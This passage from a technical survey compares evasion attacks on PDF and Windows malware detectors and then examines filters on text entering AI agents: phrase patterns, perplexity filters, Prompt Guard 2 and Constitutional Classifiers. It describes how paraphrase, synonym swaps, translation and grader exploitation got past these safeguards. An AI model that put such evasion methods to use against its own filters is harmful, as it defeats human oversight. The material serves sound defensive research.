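where f(x) is the detector's score, m is the vector of the original malicious file and λ sets the price of each change. The weakness of this simulation is that it can remove the script from the vector as if that were just another change. The detector then learns to flag vectors that no working attack would have and that may resemble harmless documents. Tong and colleagues therefore added a constraint, xᵢ = mᵢ for every conserved feature i, so that the simulated attacker has to keep the parts the real one needs.

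They tested the retrained detectors by running the search on 100 other malicious files. The table gives the percentage of files for which the search found no working version that got past the detector.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on real altered files | Retrained in feature space | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, original | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost, revised | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
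| PDFrate, numerical features | 2 | 96 | 100 | not applicable |
| PDFrate, yes-or-no features | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

Holding a handful of features fixed closed most or all of the gap between simulated and real attacks for both versions of Hidost. Every detector in the last column kept an AUROC of about 0.998 or higher on unaltered files. Holding fixed only the features that mention JavaScript, which an expert would probably pick, gave 100% for the original Hidost but only 53% for the revised one.

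Replacing PDFrate's numeric features with yes-or-no values stopped the search completely, without any retraining, which Tong and colleagues had not expected. The same measurements can therefore be fragile or robust depending on how the detector encodes them. It may have helped that adding more of something already in the file no longer changes the vector.

The advantage of the conserved features was larger against attacks that were not used in training. One of these, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose features to add. Most of the detectors retrained on real altered files caught none of its attacks, although they had resisted the search almost perfectly. Those retrained with the conserved features held fixed caught all of them. MalGAN produced only feature vectors, not files, but the researchers argue that an attacker could easily add the corresponding objects to a file. Retraining on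 real altered files made the detectors robust against the program that had produced those files, much as Smutz and Stavrou's defence worked only against the imitation they expected.

### When conserved features are not enough

A detector that uses only the conserved features is harder to evade but makes more errors on ordinary files. Tong and colleagues tested one with the 8 conserved features of the original Hidost, and the search found no evasive version of any test file. But harmless files can also have these features. In their data, 4% of harmless files used JavaScript, and 14% of malicious files didn't. With the threshold set to flag 4% of harmless files, the 8-feature detector missed 11% of the malicious ones. If a mail server received 10,000 PDF attachments, 100 of them malicious, the detector would catch 89 of those and also flag 396 harmless files, so fewer than one in five flagged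 files would be malicious. The retrained detectors avoid most of these errors because they keep the remaining features as additional evidence.

An attacker may also achieve the same effect by placing a malicious script at paths too rare to be among Hidost's features. In one test, the researchers used 376 working files, each a harmless document with a malicious script inserted at such paths. A considerable share of these files got past the detectors that used only conserved features. The retrained version of the revised Hidost did nearly 20 percentage points better, but it also missed some.

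The procedure for finding conserved features can't rule out such routes, because it deletes or replaces the objects at one path at a time and doesn't test whether the attack would still work if the script were moved elsewhere. It can also miss a necessary element that has a backup. If a file contained two triggers for the same script, deleting either one would leave the attack working, so the procedure would mark neither as conserved, although the attack needs at least one. "Conserved" therefore means conserved under the edits tried so far, on the malware tested. The 500 files in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which Tong and colleagues reused in their tests, exploited only two vulnerabilities in one brand of PDF reader.

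Even a feature that the attack needs is no use if the detector does not detect it. The PDF format allows the same name to be written in more than one way, and Tong and colleagues rewrote some names in an equivalent notation that PDF readers can read but that the pattern search in their copy of PDFrate missed. The detector that relied only on conserved features then detected none of these attacks. Canonicalisation would solve this particular problem. The version retrained with conserved features fixed still resisted 98% of the attacks, apparently because its other features provided enough evidence. Tong and colleagues find it surprising that conserved features help in training even when an attacker can get around them, and suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution.

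Some files are harder to standardise because they violate the PDF format. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) cites an earlier test in which several PDF parsers each failed to process hundreds of malware files correctly. PDF readers are often more tolerant, so a file that a detector's parser can't handle may still infect a computer.

### Guarantees and learned representations

Retraining can reduce accuracy on ordinary files more than Tong and colleagues' AUROC figures suggest. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up by Xu's group in which retraining raised the false-positive rate to as much as 85%. Liu and colleagues put the false-positive rate of Tong and colleagues' method at 4.96%, which is compatible with a high AUROC.

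Chen and colleagues tried to replace simulated attacks with a mathematical guarantee. They trained a neural network on Hidost's features and calculated the worst score that any attack in a given class could produce. One such class inserts arbitrary content into one main branch of the file's tree. For the branch that holds the pages, this covers 2^1195 possible feature vectors, far too many to test individually. On average over three such classes, they proved that 92.27% of 3,416 malicious test files would stay flagged whatever the attack within the class, with a false-positive rate of 0.56%.

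The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who make larger changes. Automated searches that weren't limited to smaller changes still evaded the detector, but one of them needed up to 21 times as many edits as it did against the comparison models. When the researchers adapted that search to the new detector, the factor fell to 3.7.

Liu and colleagues argue that all this work has improved training but left the features as superficial as before. Their detector translates each object in a PDF into text resembling low-level program code, which a language model turns into a learned representation. A second neural network combines these representations with the references between objects. They also wrote a parser that repairs common format errors before analysis. They report that their most robust version withstood every attack in their strongest test using altered files that still worked, with a false-positive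 rate of 0.07%.

If this result holds up, it is much better than any earlier compromise between robustness and false alarms. But the detector differs from older ones in its parser, its use of references and its language model, so the improvement can't be credited to learned representations alone. Its accuracy also fell from 99.93% on the baseline data to 96.62% on a larger collection. The robustness figure comes from the detector's own developers, and Hidost's developers also reported a reassuring figure before Xu and colleagues attacked their detector.

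## Windows malware: designed features compared with raw bytes

Research on Windows malware allows a cleaner comparison of designed and learned features than Liu and colleagues' PDF detector does. In 2018, two researchers used the same files to train a detector with designed features and a neural network without them. From 2019 on, competitors publicly attacked both kinds of detector.

Both detectors are static, meaning they judge a program file without running it. Running the program in a sandbox would show what it does, but Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that this takes a lot of computing and that some malware can detect the analysis and change its behaviour.

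### The EMBER feature set

A Windows program file starts with headers, which tell the operating system how to load the program. After them come sections with code, data and resources such as icons. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, released features computed from 1.1 million such files. They could not release the files themselves, partly because copyright protects many harmless programs, but they published the code that computes the features. There are eight groups:

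| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| General information | file size, number of imported and exported functions, presence of a signature |
| Headers | target machine, timestamp, version numbers |
| Imports | functions that the program uses from system libraries |
| Exports | functions that it offers to other programs |
| Sections | names, sizes and entropy, which is high for compressed or encrypted data |
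| Byte histogram | how often each of the 256 byte values occurs |
| Byte-entropy histogram | which byte values occur in more and less random stretches of the file |
| Text | number and length of readable strings, counts of web addresses and file paths |

The first five groups require a parser, while the last three treat the file as a sequence of bytes. Programs can import any of a huge number of functions, but a classifier needs a vector of fixed length. EMBER therefore uses a hash function to assign each imported function to one of 1,024 positions, so unrelated functions sometimes share a position. The first version of the full vector had 2,351 numbers. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey of attacks on Windows detectors, describes a later version with 2,381 numbers as broadly the state of the art in traditional machine learning for this task.

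Anderson and Roth trained gradient-boosted decision trees on these vectors. Each tree sorts files into up to 31 groups through a series of comparisons, such as whether a section's entropy exceeds a certain value, and assigns a number to each group. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. A file's score is based on the sum of its numbers from all 100 trees.

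### A network that reads the file itself

Raff and colleagues wanted to find out how much of the problem a neural network could solve without anyone specifying what to measure. Their network, MalConv, first replaces each byte with eight learned numbers. It can't use the byte values directly because they have no natural order: byte 65 is no closer in meaning to byte 66 than to byte 200. The network then divides the file into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 learned filters to each one. For each filter it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file,

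pₖ = max over i of aₖ(i),

where aₖ(i) is the response of filter k to window i. The last layers turn the 128 maxima into a probability that the file is malicious. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), MalConv reads at most 2 megabytes and ignores the rest of a longer file.

Taking the maximum helps because the parts of a Windows program can appear in almost any order, and the maximum is the same wherever a pattern occurs. It also helps because malware is sometimes a small addition to an otherwise harmless program, which averaging over the whole file would obscure.

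The main argument for learning from bytes is that nobody has to list the cues or keep the list up to date. The detector also doesn't need a parser, which is useful because malware often violates the file format. Raff and colleagues also found that increasing the training set from 400,000 files to 2 million raised MalConv's accuracy on one test collection from 88.1% to 94.0%. The accuracy of an older method, which looks for exact short byte sequences, fell from 87.0% to 82.6%.

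Retraining MalConv needs only new labelled files, but it is slow. Training on the smaller set took about a week on eight graphics processors, and training on the larger set took a month.

### The same files, before any attack

Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the program files behind their own dataset and tested both detectors on files from later months:

| | EMBER trees | MalConv |
|---|---|---|
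| AUROC | 0.99911 | 0.99821 |
| Malware caught at 0.1% false positives | 92.99% | 92.2% |
| Malware caught at 1% false positives | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Training time | 3 hours, after 20 hours of computing features | 10 days |

The designed features performed slightly better than the raw bytes, even with the decision trees at their default settings. The trees were also much faster to retrain. But Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively easy. They labeled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, and harmless only if none did.

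Neither approach protects against unrepresentative training data. Raff and colleagues report that models trained on harmless files from a clean Windows installation learned to recognise files from Microsoft instead of harmless files. An older Adobe classifier with only seven designed features flagged 53% of the harmless files in Anderson and Roth's test set. Other researchers had suspected that this classifier had also learned to tell Windows files from other files, though Anderson and Roth say that outdated training data could also explain the result.

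### The 2019 competition

In August 2019 the security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, helped organise a public test. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received 50 malicious programs and full access to three models: the EMBER trees, MalConv, and a variant of MalConv with no negative weights. The altered programs had to keep working, which the organisers checked in a sandbox. Contestants earned a point for each model that a program got past, for a maximum of 150.

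Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Shallow Security* how they reached 150 by combining repackaging with added content. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) reports that several contestants completely bypassed all three models. For one program, the EMBER trees went from 99.99% confidence that it was malicious to 99.99% confidence that it was harmless.

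The byte models failed even though their thresholds were set to flag files very readily. The organisers had chosen thresholds at which every model caught all 50 original malicious programs. At these thresholds, the EMBER trees flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000 harmless files, but both byte models flagged more than half. When Ceschin and colleagues ran the models on the 448 programs that come with Windows, MalConv flagged 71% of them and the EMBER trees flagged none. Modified versions of all 50 malicious programs still got past MalConv, which means they scored as less suspicious than most of the Windows programs.

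Ceschin and colleagues tried several types of change separately before combining them. Adding random data to the files affected MalConv most and the EMBER trees least. Adding enough text from harmless programs strongly affected all three models. Replacing header values got only six programs past all the models, which suggests that the trees relied on more than the headers.

MalConv did better in one test, in that packing affected its detection rate less. The researchers compressed malware from a public database with a common packing tool, which left its function unchanged. The share that the EMBER trees flagged rose from 67% to 88%, while MalConv's share rose only from 65% to 67%. The trees had apparently learned to treat packing itself as a sign of malware. But plenty of harmless software is packed too, so this cue causes false alarms, and an attacker can avoid it by not packing the file.

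These contests tested only changes to finished program files. Elastic notes that real attackers more often change the source code or the way they compile it.

### Why reading everything can be a weakness

Windows ignores some header fields in a program file, and the file can also hold data that the program never uses. MalConv has no information about which bytes affect execution. PDFrate had a similar problem when it scanned parts of a PDF that no viewer would open.

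The maximum makes this worse. Suppose, as a simplification, that MalConv's final score is a weighted sum of the 128 maxima:

score = Σ wₖpₖ.

A filter with a positive weight responds to signs of malware, and one with a negative weight responds to signs of harmless software. For example, a detector might have two filters with weights 3 and −2, and an alarm threshold of 1.5. A malicious program that produces maximum responses of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5, which triggers the alarm. If the attacker adds harmless content that raises the second filter's maximum to 0.9, the score falls to 2.7 − 1.8 = 0.9 and the program passes, even though the first filter still responds to its malicious code.

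Spammers padded their messages in the same way, but they needed many innocent words because each contributed only a little. When each filter's output is its maximum response across all windows, one window with a strong response is enough to determine that output.

Raff and colleagues examined which parts of a file MalConv relied on. In 224 programs, between 58% and 61% of the regions that influenced its verdict were in the header. They presented this as progress, because the older method, which used exact byte sequences, had relied almost entirely on the header. But it also means that most of the regions MalConv relied on lay outside the programs' code. They had expected MalConv to be considerably harder to circumvent than the older method, which may well be true, but the 2019 contestants still circumvented it.

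The EMBER trees share part of the weakness because the histograms and text counts cover the entire file. But added data doesn't change the list of imported functions unless the attacker also edits the structures that the parser reads. This may explain why random data had less effect on the trees.

### Competitions with submitted defences

In 2020 the organisers also invited defences. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports two valid entries, which joined the EMBER trees as targets. Contestants had the EMBER model itself but saw only verdicts from the other two. There was no fixed limit on queries, but a tie went to the contestant who had used fewer. About 60 people registered, and five got working malware past at least one model. The three models made 5,654 checks in total.

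Botacin and Ceschin won the attackers' contest with the maximum score, and one of the models they bypassed was their own. Another contestant was ahead when the competition closed, but he lost first place after a software error was corrected. For the last five days, the error had caused the system to accept every program as working, even those that crashed. Evasion counts are of little use without a reliable check that the attack still works.

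The winning defence combined several different classifiers with measures against content that has no role in execution, and it took earlier submissions into account. Its developers report in *Against All Odds* (2020) that it withstood various attacks by independent contestants. But Botacin and Ceschin earned the maximum score, which means they got every program past this system too.

CUJO AI also checked ten of the original programs and their altered versions with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. On average, 79% of the products flagged the originals and 62% flagged the altered versions. Detection thus fell much less than it did for the research models, though nobody had tailored the altered files to evade these commercial products.

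Six models took part in the 2021 MLSEC competition, each with a false-positive rate below 1%. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), attackers submitted almost 90,000 altered programs, and the best models missed fewer than 0.2% of them. Yet the leading contestants each got altered versions of between 25 and 32 of the original malicious programs past all six models. This is possible because an attacker can submit many versions of one program and needs only one to pass. At a rate of 0.2%, a model would miss 180 of 90,000 submissions.

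The winners, again Ceschin and Botacin, used 600 queries for 196 evasions, or about three per evasion. They had also submitted the best defence, and CUJO AI thinks that knowing it gave them a slight advantage. Still, it was the first year of the competition in which nobody reached the maximum score.

### Models that added content cannot mislead

The variant of MalConv without negative weights blocks the trick in the two-filter example. If every wₖ is zero or positive, the score can fall only if one of the maxima falls. Adding content to the end of a file keeps the existing windows and adds new ones, which can't lower a maximum. In the example, the second filter would have to be removed because its weight is negative, and the program would score 2.7 with or without the harmless content.

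The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites or compresses the malicious part, or who moves bytes so that they fall into different windows. The 2019 contestants got all 50 programs past this model too. Ceschin and colleagues found that enough added text alone strongly affected the model. That is inconsistent with the argument, so the real model evidently didn't meet all the assumptions.

It also makes the model flag more harmless files, because the model can no longer use evidence that a file is harmless. At the competition's thresholds, the model flagged 88% of the programs that come with Windows, compared with 71% for the ordinary MalConv. It flagged 81% of their libraries, the files of shared code that programs load, compared with 56%.

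Another approach is to keep designed features but choose ones that are hard to change, like the conserved features of PDF malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) tested this with eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detectors had caught before they were altered. One of the detectors classifies a file by its nearest neighbours among the training examples. Every program evaded this classifier when it used EMBER's features, but it still detected 93.5% of them when it used a hand-picked set of robust features.

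The paper considered the best compromise to be a random forest (a collection of independently trained decision trees) using the hand-picked features. It resisted the attacks on 98.5% of the programs and had an AUROC of 0.946. The paper attributes the trade-off to the size of EMBER, whose many features give the detector more information but also include more fragile ones that an attacker can exploit.

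Adversarial training (retraining on altered attacks) can raise robustness further. A neural network that combined it with the paper's own method, ERDALT, resisted every attack, but its AUROC was only 0.855. Computing time is another obstacle for models that read bytes. *EXE-Bench* (2026) cites work from 2024 that, according to its title, trains robust detectors of this kind "in hours, not months".

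### Certificates and what they cover

Certified methods give a guarantee that covers every change within a stated class, like the one Chen and colleagues proved for their PDF detector. A common way to get such a guarantee is to classify many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combine the verdicts. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that this suits malware poorly, because attackers usually put their material in specific places instead of scattering it. Its method classifies one chunk of the file at a time, with the rest removed.

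If the majority decides, the guarantee follows from counting votes. Let m chunks count as malicious and b as harmless. An attacker who alters k chunks can reduce m by at most k and increase b by at most k, so the file stays flagged as long as

m − b > 2k.

If an attacker adds k chunks without changing the others, only b can grow, so the verdict holds as long as m − b > k. In a file with 20 chunks, 15 of them flagged, m − b is 10, so the verdict would hold if any 4 chunks were altered or any 9 were added. An attacker can still change the verdict by adding enough harmless material.

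Voting also loses an advantage of MalConv's maximum, which can pick up a small malicious addition to a large harmless program. The addition touches few chunks, so the majority would outvote them. Raff and colleagues had tried training on separate chunks but abandoned the approach because accuracy on new files was often only 65% to 80%. Most chunks of a malicious program contain nothing malicious, so the network memorised them instead of learning a general pattern.

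*RS-Del* (2023) uses random deletions to certify robustness up to a limit in edit distance, which is the number of bytes an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. The guarantee covers changes anywhere in the file, but an attacker can quickly exceed any such limit by adding a large block.

Detectors with designed features can also have certificates. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) adds noise to groups of features during training and use, and estimates for each file how much noise the verdict can withstand. It reports better robustness to artificial noise and to rewritten malware, with strong performance on unaltered files. However, its certificate covers distances in feature space, and the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues describe make it hard to translate such a distance into a list of edits that the detector would withstand. The paper leaves more complex real-world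 attacks to future work.

### EMBER2024 and the current position

The models in the 2019 competition were trained on files collected up to 2018, and researchers still use EMBER classifiers from that period. For example, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses one trained on the 2018 data. Elastic warned in 2019 that none of the competition's models was suitable for production, so high evasion rates against such a classifier are weak evidence about current products.

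*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) replaced the dataset with one of 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024, including Android, Linux and PDF files. It kept designed features and extended the vector to 2,568 numbers. The new features include 76 text patterns, details of the program's digital signature, and 88 kinds of parser errors and warnings. Malware packed or modified after compilation often doesn't parse cleanly, so a careless change of form can now count as evidence that a file is malicious.

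Decision trees trained on the first 52 weeks caught 94.48% of the malware from the following 12 weeks, with 1% false positives. This is lower than the 98.2% from 2018, but the new labels also make the task harder. A file counts as malicious if five independent antivirus products flag it, so the set includes malware that is less obvious.

Joyce and colleagues also assembled a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores the share of files that are malware. The trees scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 on the challenge files mixed with 303,000 harmless ones.

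Part of the drop occurred because precision falls when attacks are rare, and malware made up only 2% of the second mixture, compared with half of the ordinary test set. But another test, which mixed the same harmless files with 2,709 malicious ones from families missing from the training data, suggests that rarity isn't the main reason. Malware was even rarer there, at 0.9%, and the trees still scored 0.899, so the challenge files were harder to recognise than new families of malware.

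The files came from real use, without unaltered originals for comparison, so the reason for this result is unclear. Some may be disguised versions of known malware, and others may lack anything that EMBER measures.

Work on raw bytes continues. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) applies a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but still describes input length as a major challenge, since a program can exceed several million bytes. Other recent work treats the choice of detector as a trade-off. *EXE-Bench* ranks Windows detectors by how suitable they are for practical use, and *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) considers accuracy, efficiency and robustness together. EMBER2024's published results come only from decision trees on designed features, so they don't show whether a network that reads bytes would have caught more of the 6,315 files.

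## Filters that read the text entering an agent

Like a static malware detector, which classifies a program before it runs, a filter on incoming text has to classify a web page or an email before the agent acts on it. But a planted instruction is easier to rewrite than a program, because it only has to make sense to the agent, and a language model can interpret many wordings. Developers first matched incoming text against listed patterns, then measured how unusual it was, and later trained classifiers on labelled attacks.

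### Phrase lists and regular expressions

Regular expressions make a phrase list more flexible. One expression can match any of several verbs followed within a few words by any of several nouns. These filters are fast, and the operator can see which rule caused an alarm.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested 26 detectors of this type from prompt-shield, his own open-source tool. They caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from a public collection made up mostly of direct orders to disregard earlier instructions, which the patterns were written to catch. They caught one of 60 from another public collection, made up mostly of paraphrases.

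Munirathinam also ran the patterns on 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks that he hadn't used to design them. They caught about 92% of the attacks with an explicit override and about 99% of those that tried to extract data, which tend to contain a web address or an account identifier. When the planted instruction read like an ordinary task, they caught about 37% on average. He describes 35% to 45% as a ceiling for pattern matching on these subtler attacks, but his own results for different groups of them range from 11.7% to 75.4%, so the average depends heavily on which attacks are included.

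Patterns can also match harmless requests. The same detectors flagged 56 of 176 harmless tasks in an agent benchmark, apparently because ordinary administrative work uses vocabulary similar to that of attacks.

### Measuring how surprising a text is

A language model estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how badly the model predicted a text of N tokens:

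log PPL = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A perplexity filter flags text whose perplexity is above a threshold. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, uses the lowest threshold that lets all of its unaltered prompts through.

The filter originally targeted automated attacks that search for token strings to make a model comply, because such strings usually look like gibberish. Suppose the model gives each token of a 90-token paragraph a probability of 1/10, so the paragraph has a perplexity of 10. Ten strange tokens, each with a probability of 1/1,000, have a perplexity of 1,000. But if an attacker adds them to the paragraph, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 16, because the formula averages over all 100 tokens. Calculating perplexity separately for short windows of text avoids this dilution.

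*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions. Both caught every attack the search program produced, but perplexity filtering also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. When the search also optimized for low perplexity, its prompts almost always passed the whole-text filter and sometimes passed the windowed one, but they were less effective as attacks.

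False alarms may be a bigger problem for agents, which handle a lot of text that isn't prose. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold and window size may not suit all inputs. According to the paper, the filter will probably work only against attacks that people can't read.

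*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) supports this expectation. It audited a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to do something its safety training should prevent. The detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 successful jailbreaks got through. The detector is blind to these prompts in the sense introduced earlier, because normal prose has no unusual feature for an attacker to remove.

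### Classifiers trained on labelled attacks

A trained classifier represents each token as a set of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens, and a final layer turns these numbers into a score. Training adjusts the model so that labelled attacks score high and harmless texts score low. The classifier can therefore recognise some paraphrases of earlier attacks even when they share none of the listed phrases.

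The text classifier in LlamaFirewall belongs to Meta's Prompt Guard line. Chennabasappa and colleagues trained the line's second generation on harmless web pages and prompts, known attacks, artificial attacks and the results of red-team tests, in which people tried to break earlier versions. They also gave it a narrower task. The first generation was designed to detect attempts to redirect an agent in general, which caused too many false alarms because a filter without access to the user's request can't distinguish legitimate instructions from illegitimate ones.

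Prompt Guard 2 targets only explicit jailbreak techniques, which Chennabasappa and colleagues describe as repetitive and rich in patterns. Their test set also focused on these techniques, so the large rise in recall over the first generation probably reflects a better match between the classifier and the test as well as better training.

They also applied the larger Prompt Guard 2 model to recorded agent sessions from the AgentDojo benchmark. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. But all the attacks used one style of injection, and nobody revised them in response to the filter. They warn that Prompt Guard may not be enough against more varied attacks and recommend combining it with AlignmentCheck, which monitors the agent's behaviour.

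### The difference in reading ability

All these filters share a weakness because the filter and the agent are separate programs that receive the same text but differ in what they can interpret. An attacker can write an instruction in any form that the agent can follow but the filter can't recognise. PDFrate had a related problem, because it parsed files differently from PDF readers. Here the agent can also interpret more than the filter, and each improvement in the agent's model can let it follow instructions in new forms that the filter still doesn't recognise.

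These filters tend to be small to limit computation. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters and takes 92 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on a data-centre processor, while the smaller has 22 million and takes 19 milliseconds. The smaller model had an AUROC of 0.995 on English prompts but 0.942 on a set of machine translations into eight other languages. The larger model scored 0.995 on the translations. The smaller filter ranks some translated attacks as less suspicious than harmless text, and an agent that can read all these languages would follow some of them.

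An unusual form can also make the agent less capable, so the attacker may get worse answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this for two attacks that broke up a request and disguised the answer. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The researchers note that this difference suggests attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

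### Canonicalisation

Canonicalising the text, or converting it to a standard form, before the filter scores it can reduce the difference. The filter then computes h(φ(c(z))) instead of h(φ(z)), where c is the conversion. If c covers the change of form between z and z′, then c(z) = c(z′) and both versions must get the same score, whether the features are designed or learned. Adding training data cannot guarantee this.

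Chennabasappa and colleagues made a small change to how Prompt Guard 2 divides text into tokens so that extra spaces and fragmented words would have less effect. Engineers can write rules for differences in spacing, letter case, or alternative codes for one character because it's clear which texts count as equivalent. But someone has to think of each equivalence first, and such rules leave every other difference in place. Paraphrases are especially hard to cover because no standard form exists for all the sentences that could express the same request.

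Conversion can also remove differences that matter, such as the spacing in some programming languages or the capitals in a password. To preserve them, the filter can inspect a converted copy while the agent receives the original, but then the agent may act on something the conversion removed from the copy.

A language model can also do the conversion. In some of the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model translate disguised text into plain English before grading the answers. A model can convert more forms than hand-written rules can, but only those it can interpret.

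### Seven techniques borrowed from other fields

Munirathinam proposes seven techniques that use evidence other than fixed patterns or a trained classifier's score. In his own tool, he has implemented four of them and tested three on attack data. He was motivated by published red-team studies, which he says show that attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded in most attempts against every defence tested.

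The most successful technique is sequence alignment, which biologists use to find related stretches of DNA or protein despite mutations. The detector compares a text with 187 known attack sequences. An exact word match adds 3 points, a synonym from the same hand-made group adds 2, and a mismatch or an inserted word subtracts 1. A perfect match with a four-word sequence scores 12. A paraphrase with two exact words, two listed synonyms and one extra word scores 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 9. If the detector divides by the perfect score, the result is 0.75, above its threshold of 0.6.

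The patterns alone caught 1 of the 60 attacks in the collection of paraphrases. Adding alignment raised this to 14 without flagging any of the 56 harmless texts. It also raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless prompts designed to resemble attacks.

The 15 synonym groups act as a partial canonicalisation. To test words outside them, Munirathinam took 20 attacks, 19 of which the alignment detector caught, and replaced the listed words with synonyms that were in none of the groups. The detector caught none of the new versions. The test is small, but the groups are public, so a real attacker could make the same substitutions.

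The second technique, taken from the study of authorship, divides a document into overlapping 50-token windows and computes nine hand-designed features for each, such as average sentence length and the share of capital letters. A large change between neighbouring windows suggests that someone else wrote part of the text. On an artificial benchmark, adding this detector to the patterns raised the number of attacks caught from 24 to all 30, with no false alarms on 50 harmless documents.

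Munirathinam built that benchmark knowing what the detector measured, and its attacks were conspicuous. He therefore generated 50 business documents from templates and planted instructions in 30 of them, written in the same tone as the surrounding text. The style detector caught none of the 30 and flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. It also can't catch attacks in texts under 100 tokens, which it skips because its features are unstable on short samples.

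Fatigue tracking is a defense against attackers who test many drafts, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did. It counts inputs from one source that score just below the threshold, and lowers the threshold for that source if there are too many. In a test with a threshold of 0.7, ten inputs that scored 0.65 passed, and the detector then blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63. An input with the same score from another source still passed. This confirms that the software works as designed, but no test has measured it against real attackers, who could avoid being counted by testing their drafts on a private copy of the tool.

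The fourth implemented technique gives the agent decoy tools that have no legitimate use and treats any call to one as an attack. This can detect a hijacked agent however the attacker worded the instruction, but it misses attacks that use only the agent's real tools. The detector also raises an alarm when a text mentions a decoy's name, which could be harmless. So far Munirathinam has checked the technique only with software tests.

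The other three techniques are only designs:

- A prediction market would combine the detectors' scores and give more weight to those that had been accurate in the past.
- A frequency analysis of token-by-token perplexity would look for a sudden change where a planted passage begins. It might struggle with passages that match the surrounding style, as the style detector did.
- Taint tracking would label data by origin and stop a tool call if its arguments came from an untrusted source without passing an approved check. It doesn't depend on the wording at all.

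Munirathinam argues that the techniques are stronger together. With the trained classifier switched off, the patterns, alignment and style detector together caught 22 of the 30 attacks in the business documents and raised two false alarms. They caught all 18 attacks meant to steal data, change the agent's role or misuse tools, but only one of six meant to extract the agent's confidential instructions.

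In another test, the full system caught all 20 short attacks written to escape the style detector. The trained classifier would have caught all 20 by itself, and the rest of the system caught 14 without it. But the attacks targeted only one detector, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who adapts to all of it.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

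Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are stronger evidence that learned filters can withstand changes of form. They protect a chatbot against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes questions and answers for each kind, and other programs change their form but keep their meaning, for example by translating or paraphrasing them. The classifiers are trained on these texts, on attacks that a model generated from descriptions of known techniques, and on a large pool of harmless text.

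This method trains the classifier on many forms with the same label, whereas canonicalisation reduces many forms to one before classification. It gives no guarantee, but the classifier may also learn to recognise forms that are not in the training data. Detection generally improved when the researchers trained on more transformations.

The system has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's answer. The second updates its score with each new token and can stop an answer partway through. An attacker therefore has to disguise both the question and a detailed answer. Because the answer has to remain useful to the attacker, the disguise can change its form but can remove little of the harmful information.

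The first prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then enlarged the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the new version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. The new version required 23.7% more computation and reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The test included forms of attack that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the result did not depend only on recognizing known disguises.

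Anthropic also paid people to attack the prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it and could earn up to $15,000. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. None of the 113 reports described one, even when answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automatic grading. Some made the question so innocuous that the answer lost much of its harmful use, and others produced answers so long that they happened to mention enough of the expected terms. Both show how hard it is to establish that two versions of an attack have the same effect.

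The system did worse in a later public demonstration. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, reports that 339 people attacked it for up to seven days in February 2025. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. It helped the attackers that an automatic grader gave them quick feedback and that the company left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

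### Reading both sides of the conversation

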